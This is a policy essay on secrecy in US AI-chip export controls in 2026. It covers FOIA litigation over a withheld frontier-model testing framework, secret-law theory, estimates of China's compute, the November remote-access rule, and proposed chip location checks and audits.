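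According to the court's history of the clause, Congress rejected a less secretive rule in 1979. Representative Dan Quayle had proposed that the government disclose the goods, destination, end use and quantity six months after granting a licence, but keep the companies' names and the price confidential. Under that rule, the public would have known by 11 November 2026 at the latest, eight days before the committee's release, how many H200s and similar chips BIS had approved for China, but not which companies would get them.

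In the later case, the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, asked in 1999 for records of licence applications for China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Commerce released totals but withheld the details. The Export Administration Act had expired in 1994, and the President had kept the controls in force by executive order under an emergency-powers law. The group argued that Exemption 3 requires a statute, and that no confidentiality statute was in force when exporters filed the applications or when the group requested the records.

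Writing for a two-to-one majority in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003), Judge Rogers rejected this argument. She reasoned that every version of the export law since 1949 had contained a confidentiality clause and that Congress expected presidents to fill the gaps between versions. She added that Congress had renewed the act in 2000 partly to protect these records. Judge Randolph dissented, writing that "The statute has expired but its legislative history is good law." His reading of the word "statute" was better than the majority's, although Rogers gave the better account of what Congress wanted.

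ECRA has no expiry date, so a requester can no longer use the Wisconsin Project's argument against BIS. A requester could instead argue that the new clause is too broad. In a 1978 case that Rogers describes, the same court refused to apply Exemption 3 to an earlier export law because it covered all "information obtained" under the act, which was too general. The new clause lists licences and several other kinds of record, which are probably exempt, but it does not list is-informed letters. To withhold one, BIS would have to rely on the phrase "other operations", which is nearly as general as the wording the court rejected, and explain how a letter that BIS wrote is information it received from someone else. BIS could reply that it also writes licences, which Congress clearly protected. A requester would have a reasonable chance of winning, at least for the legal and technical parts of a letter.

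### The framework for testing frontier models

A revealing records case from 2026 concerns a scheme outside ECRA, although BIS is one of the defendants. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI developers to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them. "Trusted partners" would then get the models before the general public. Officials finished a framework for this by the start of August but did not publish it.

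Under the order, only the benchmarks for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" are to be classified, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit group. An unnamed White House official acknowledged on 3 August that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that major AI companies reviewed it in Washington the next day. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) gives two defences of the secrecy, national security and the fact that the document was still changing. It also quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none "to hide how the program works".

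Critics regard the framework as licensing under another name. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls it a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The White House calls it voluntary. Mondaq notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but suggests that developers may still find it hard to refuse because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation. Commerce had shown in June that it could cut off a model's foreign users in an evening, and two weeks later OpenAI had limited a release at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, however, called his company's review of its Astra model "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

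Publishing the framework would show what developers agree to, but it might not settle this argument. Even if the text described every step as optional, a developer could still take part because it feared an is-informed letter. A developer that openly declined and then released its model would be better evidence. Outsiders may not learn of such a case, because neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who took part.

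On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy requested records from BIS, the Treasury, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal policy on computer security. The group asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, the participants and the terms for taking part. It asked the agencies to expedite the requests because developers were already releasing models under the framework. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days, and BIS and the Treasury had not replied when the group sued on 1 September.

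The science office soon produced 132 pages. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and commentator, published some of them and complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of some people involved. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the government's later refusal came despite an agreement that month. If that agreement covered only what to search for and when to answer, the government could refuse to release anything without breaking it.

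### What the index of withheld records reveals

An agency that withholds records in a FOIA case normally has to list them and explain why. Lawyers call the list a Vaughn index, after the 1973 case that established the practice. Protect Democracy asked for one in advance in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), along with an account of how much of each document the government could not disclose.

The government supplied its index on 30 October. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page.

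| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the President. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3.

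The practice came before the written framework. On 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials told a company which partners had clearance. One of the 28 records is a letter from Commerce, possibly the 26 June letter in which Lutnick listed Anthropic's partners. If so, the government is withholding in full a letter that the press has already quoted.

Officials said they withheld the 28 messages because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. So developers apparently propose partners from among their own customers, and officials clear them. A company that is not already a customer may have no way to apply. Confidentiality is a fairly good reason to withhold the partners' names, but a poor reason to withhold the criteria for choosing them.

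In its answer on legal authority, the government cited only a draft of the executive order, written nine days before the President signed the final version. The draft apparently includes a discussion of legal powers by the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The index lists no finished legal opinion. There may not be one, or the Justice Department, which is not a defendant, may have the only copies. The index also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

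Some of the claims for withholding the framework look weak. Courts have long held that Exemption 5 does not protect a policy an agency has adopted, because the public is entitled to know an agency's "working law". Officials labelled the executive order as a draft in the index but did not label the framework as one, and the White House official said in August that the framework was finished. Forlini described the text that companies saw on 4 August as the current draft, which slightly supports the government's case. The 2015 act also seems a poor basis for withholding the framework, because it protects information that companies share about computer threats, and the government wrote the framework itself.

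Exemption 1 is harder to overcome, because judges usually defer to officials on national security. But the claim conflicts with what the White House official said in August. Officials may have classified the framework afterwards, the White House official may have been wrong, or only some passages may be classified. If only some are, the government would normally have to release the rest, but it told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out any part. At seven pages, the framework is also short for a document with detailed tests. The sensitive benchmarks are probably in the separate classified process that the order created, which would leave less in the framework to protect.

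A judge could read the seven pages in private and order the government to release some or all of them. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by early November. Protect Democracy asked for the records by 30 September so that Congress could use them in deciding whether to renew the 2015 act. It received only a list of titles, a month after that date.

### Is this secret law?

Some critics object to unpublished controls on principle, even if a records statute allows the government to withhold them. They argue that the government must publish these controls because they function as law and people must be able to know the law.

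The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic defence of the first premise in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king who fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is keeping his rules from the people who are supposed to follow them. At minimum, Fuller required only that a ruler make a rule available to the people it affects. But he also argued for publishing rules more widely, so that the public can criticise them and notice when officials ignore them.

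Elizabeth Goitein, in *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016), and Dakota Rudesill, in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), apply this idea to national security. Both distinguish secret law from secret facts. A government may have to hide where an agent works or how it intercepts a message. It needs a much better reason to hide the rules its officials apply, because citizens cannot vote on or challenge rules they do not know about.

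Whether an unpublished control functions as law depends on whom it binds and how general it is.

| Control | Who has to follow it | Who gets to read or hear it | How general it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | The named company | That company | One company, but sometimes all its future products above a limit |
| Licence condition | The exporter and any party it binds | The same | One licence, unless BIS uses the same term for everyone |
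| Spoken reading of a published rule | Every exporter | Whoever was in the room | Completely general |
| Framework for frontier models | Developers that take part | Those developers | Every covered model |

A defender of BIS can reply that the regulated company does get notice. This is a good answer for companies that receive is-informed letters. Nvidia, for example, could read the rule that applied to it. Such notice meets Fuller's minimum and what Rudesill calls the anti-Kafka principle, that the government should never use secret law to make conduct a crime. The answer fails for spoken readings, because companies that were not in the room face the same penalties as those that were. Notice to the recipient also does not help outsiders whose position changes, such as Legion's Canadian developers, who lost access to Fable 5 because of a letter Commerce sent to someone else. Nor does it address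 Fuller's worry about officials who ignore their own rules.

Most of what a licence contains, such as the buyer, the price and the delivery address, concerns one sale rather than a general rule. Publishing these details would tell competitors a lot about the seller without telling other exporters much about the law. But a term that BIS puts in every licence of a certain kind works as a general rule. For example, BIS seems to have capped H200 approvals at 75,000 chips for each seller and customer, and any company preparing an application would have wanted to know that. BIS could publish the cap as a policy without releasing any licences.

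The White House has a different answer for the testing framework, which is that developers can decline to take part. If they really can do so without consequences, the framework binds nobody and is not law in Fuller's sense. It still affects companies that never agreed to it, because officials use it to decide which customers get a powerful model early. A business that loses a contract to a trusted partner cannot find out how it could have become one itself.

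The argument therefore supports less disclosure than its conclusion suggests. It is strong for official readings of the rules, standard licence terms, the legal and technical parts of is-informed letters and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but weak for individual applications and the evidence behind them. Where officials have a real security reason to withhold a rule, Rudesill would have them announce that the rule exists, show it to Congress and set a date for it to expire or become public. BIS took the first step in September 2022, when it acknowledged its letters to chip companies, but has never published them, even though rules based on them have been public since that October.

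## What hidden controls mean for governing computing power

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it depends on. Chips are suited to this because they are expensive physical objects that only a few companies make, so a government can in principle count them. But the government also has to know who uses the chips, not just where they are and who owns them, because a chip in Malaysia may belong to an American cloud company and run a Chinese company's model.

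Ownership of computing power is much easier to estimate than its use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. But when ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, none would say.

### How missing records widen a national total

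ChinaTalk's middle estimate for China is 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The range for lawfully bought foreign chips is only 175,000 H100e wide, because the sellers publish accounts. The ranges for smuggled chips and for chips used remotely are each more than 1.1 million wide. Together these two ranges account for 77 percent of the uncertainty, and enforcement records would narrow them most.

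The published range seems to run from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The true total would lie near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the usual method of combining them, taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

ChinaTalk's estimate of demand came to nearly the same total, but it is less certain than the match suggests because it depends heavily on what share of China's chips are working at a given moment. ChinaTalk used 20 percent, within a range of 10 to 30. Halving the share doubles the number of chips China needs for the same work, so the total would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

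Some disagreements between estimates are only about which chips to count. ChinaTalk's total, which includes chips abroad, is 14 percent of its world estimate of 20 million H100e. Without those chips, the share falls to 9 percent, close to the 10 percent that Epoch AI gets from customs records and data on Chinese production.

Official figures are also ambiguous. A Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, but the report does not give the precision of the calculations. The total equals about 2.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic and 1.3 million if he meant 8-bit. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* includes a very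 close industry forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, but it does not give the precision either.

### Adding the approved chips

Licence records that Congress released in November show that BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for China by May 2026. ChinaTalk left pending orders for these chips out of its estimate. An H200 is as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so each chip left out can lower the estimated total by one H100e.

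| Share delivered | Chips added | China's total (H100e) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.80 million | – |
| 2.3% (reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August) | 20,000 | 2.82 million | 1% |
| 11–23% (range implied by Nvidia's licensed sales from August to October) | 96,000–200,000 | 2.90–3.00 million | 3–7% |
| Half | 439,934 | 3.24 million | 16% |
| All | 879,868 | 3.68 million | 31% |

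Even full delivery would leave the total well inside ChinaTalk's existing range. An analyst who learned the exact number delivered would still face a range more than three times as wide as the approved quantity. But full delivery would almost triple lawful purchases, the best-known part of the estimate. AMD's chips would also raise the full-delivery total slightly, because the MI325X is about a third faster than an H100. If AMD's share was 225,000, the approved chips come to at least 950,000 H100e.

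Before the records came out, outsiders had to work from the published cap, which was half of American sales. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to one million chips. Saif Khan, a former White House official, in Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, put the figure at about two million. That many would have raised China's total by 71 percent. Both were estimates of what the rule allowed, so the lower number of approvals doesn't prove either wrong.

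Shipment counts can mislead too. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Few of these can have been licensed H200s, since the head of BIS said in July that very few had shipped. IDC did not say which models it counted or whether it included smuggled chips, so an analyst who added its figure to the smuggling estimates could count the same chips twice.

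These figures also go out of date quickly. ChinaTalk's estimate mostly covers chips acquired through 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the chips it helps Google make alone came to 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than twice the total BIS had approved for China by May.

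### The November 2026 rule

Remote use is the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to regulate it directly on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS judges applications case by case.

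The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP". The EAR's instructions for licence applications, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August, define this as the sum of the TPP of each chip. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and TPP multiplies that by the number of bits:

*1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP per chip*

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips*

The Vanguard USA cites a similar figure of about 750. For Nvidia's newer B200, which ChinaTalk rates at 2.5 H100s, the limit is about 300 chips.

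The limit applies to computing capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company that rents 757 H200s, just under the limit, for a year can do as much work as one that rents 9,084 for a month, but only the short rental needs a licence. A company could also stay under the limit at each site by renting 750 at each of ten sites. BIS tried to prevent this by adding up "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An outsider can see two buildings but not how their networks divide a job, which makes it hard to tell whether they are linked.

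The BIS rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, if the company files a report. The same chips can train a language model, so whether the exemption applies depends on what the data centre runs.

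The supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask, but they still rely on the data centre for the answer.

BIS separately added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that were already covered. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt in the five new countries, subject to monthly reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement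 for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities, but BIS's summary names only the five new countries.

The last main change affects chip designers that hire factories such as TSMC. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise, and it has now closed some of the ways to do so. "Approved" or "authorized" designers can avoid much of the difficulty. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has approved them. Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

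| Part of the rule | What outsiders can check | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres serving Chinese companies | The threshold, and large leases that become public | Customer lists, amounts rented and licence decisions |
| Recommender exemption | The definition | The reports and what the chips run |
| Five new countries | Customs totals | Licences and the monthly reports |
| Chip designers | Where a designer has its headquarters | Applications for approval and BIS's reasons |
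| Penalties for countries that "tolerate evasion" | Any penalty BIS announces | How much evasion BIS considers tolerable |

BIS can also impose the data-centre requirement on a single company by notice (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Two suppliers with similar customers could therefore have different duties.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If the chips are as fast as B200s, the lease provides 250,000 H100e, about a quarter of ChinaTalk's middle estimate for all remote use. One confidential licensing decision could therefore change China's estimated total by 9 percent. BIS will learn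 more about remote use from the applications and reports, but the public may know less than before about which leases are still running.

Some effects of the controls will be visible even when the enforcement details are not public. For example, the Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information. But the cancellation does not show what BIS would have decided, because Moonshot may have pulled out before anyone applied for a license.

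Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia verbally told its cloud partners to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. The number may come from BIS's claim that its 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. If so, Nvidia is enforcing its own version of a disputed government interpretation through its sales staff's conversations with partners, and a data centre that wants to challenge the quota has no written rule to cite.

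### What technical checks would show, and to whom

A chip that could prove where it is would reduce the need to trust paperwork. Modern AI chips contain a unique secret key, which lets them prove their identity when a server sends them a message. The server measures how long the reply takes. Because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the reply sets a limit on the distance:

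*maximum distance = 200 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be across the border in Johor, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since ordinary internet traffic takes detours. If officials accepted any reply under 30 milliseconds to avoid false alarms, a smuggler in Shenzhen with a direct private line could pass the check.

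Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic version of the check for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own, which should first appear on Blackwell chips. They put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The check works only once a chip is running and connected, so it would miss a theft from a warehouse until the chip failed to report. Someone who took over one of the servers could also fake the result.

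The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. It cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as a bill in September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current term ends.

Location checks would help with smuggled chips but do almost nothing about remote use. A chip in Johor that a Chinese company rents would pass the check. Avellar and Grunewald therefore compare ten methods that they think could be in place within about a year, covering location, buyers and use. Their ratings are their own judgements, since nobody has tested the methods against each other.

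| Method | What it would show | Who would see the result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Whether sampled chips went where the paperwork claims | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low |
| On-site inspections | Which chips are there that day | Auditor and BIS | High |
| Remote video inspections and guided video tours | The same, more cheaply | Auditor and BIS | Medium |
| Random return requests | Whether the owner can produce a particular chip | BIS | High |
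| Response-time checks | That a running chip is near a server | Chip maker, and BIS on request | High |
| Customer checks, and audits of them | Who controls the buyer, and whether the exporter asked | Exporter, auditor and BIS | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Whether a customer's story is plausible | Auditor and BIS | Low |
| Audits of cloud use | How much computing each customer received | Cloud company, auditor and BIS | Medium |

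None of these would automatically produce public results. Most of the reports would go to BIS through an online system that does not exist yet, and the independent auditors would need an accreditation scheme that BIS has not set up. The November rule makes the cloud audits more relevant than they were in September, because somebody now has to work out whether a customer is over the threshold. An auditor would calculate the customer's computing use by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use and the time they ran. But a customer can spread its work over several providers, so the providers would have to compare records.

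Random return requests could produce the most useful public number. BIS would pick chips by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a share *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* requests find at least one missing chip is:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 10 percent of chips are missing, 30 random requests will find at least one missing chip about 96 percent of the time. If 300 randomly chosen chips are all accounted for, BIS can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are missing. Current smuggling estimates use detection rates from tax evasion and fraud, and a random sample would replace that guess with a measurement for the sampled chips. BIS could publish the result for a whole region without revealing whom it suspects.

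The obstacle is that BIS would need a register of chips and owners, including resales abroad. Owners might also send convincing fakes. The disruption should be small, though. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American computing centre, which already replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because they failed.

Whether such checks replace trust in BIS depends on who runs them. If Nvidia operates the servers and reports only to BIS, a foreign government has to trust both. If that government can send its own messages to the chips and check the signed replies, it needs to trust them much less.

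### Allies, countries in the middle, and China

Critics argue that hidden controls weaken cooperation because partners cannot check whether everyone is complying. The H200 approvals support this argument. While members of Congress were pressing the Netherlands to restrict more of ASML's sales to China, BIS was approving almost 880,000 AI chips for Chinese companies, and the public did not learn the total until November. A Dutch minister asked to restrict sales has good reason to want to know that total before agreeing.

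However, governments can show one another what they hide from the public. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of their chip-making equipment even though the 2023 understanding was unpublished, and the secrecy may even have helped them avoid naming China. Secrecy between the governments themselves is what damages this kind of cooperation, and outsiders can't measure it. The Dutch government may have known about the H200 licences long before newspapers reported them.

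The argument is stronger for countries such as Malaysia. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements, but has not explained how it will judge them. Malaysian officials cannot see the American shipping records and licence files that might reveal a front company, and BIS often does not know what leaves Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Matching those disclosures against American export records could reveal missing chips that neither government would find alone, but BIS would have to share its records.

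An agreement with China would be harder, and publishing export licences would do little to make it possible. Suppose the two countries agreed to limit large training runs. A cluster of 10,000 H200s, which James describes as genuine frontier-training capacity, is less than 0.4 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. A country could hide dozens of such clusters within the uncertainty of its national total. Inspectors would have to check data centres directly and look for undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because they concentrated on declared sites.

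Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export enforcement could serve as a trial for such checks. That seems right for the technical methods, but less so for the institutions that would run them. About a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate comes from Chinese chips, which American software would not cover. Beijing also summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, so it is unlikely to accept location checks that an American company controls. The United States and China would need equipment that both could inspect.

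### Does discretion make controls faster?

Defenders of discretion are right that published thresholds go out of date. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5 times a year, the share of the market that 12 million TPP represents will fall to about a sixth of its current level in two years. Companies also design products to fit under a fixed limit, and a letter can stop sales of those products the same day.

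But BIS also moved quickly on the November rule, which took effect three days after its release, and still published it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that calling the rule "interim final" let Commerce skip much of the usual process and take comments afterwards. BIS could act this quickly because ECRA exempts it from ordinary rulemaking, and that exemption does not require BIS to keep anything secret.

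The slow response to remote access also counts against the idea that discretion makes governments adapt quickly. After BIS restricted sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in October 2023, Chinese companies increasingly rented chips abroad. BIS took three years to publish a rule on this, although it now maintains that the 2023 rule already let it act. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. More secrecy would not have resolved the legal doubt or the disagreement.

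Private letters are most useful for a few weeks, when officials have to stop a particular sale before buyers can stockpile. For slower changes, Avellar and Grunewald suggest tying a threshold to a known quantity, such as the industry's annual output of computing power. BIS could publish the formula once and update the number each year. A data centre in Johor could then plan for next year's limit, and the Malaysian government could check whether the data centre was under it.
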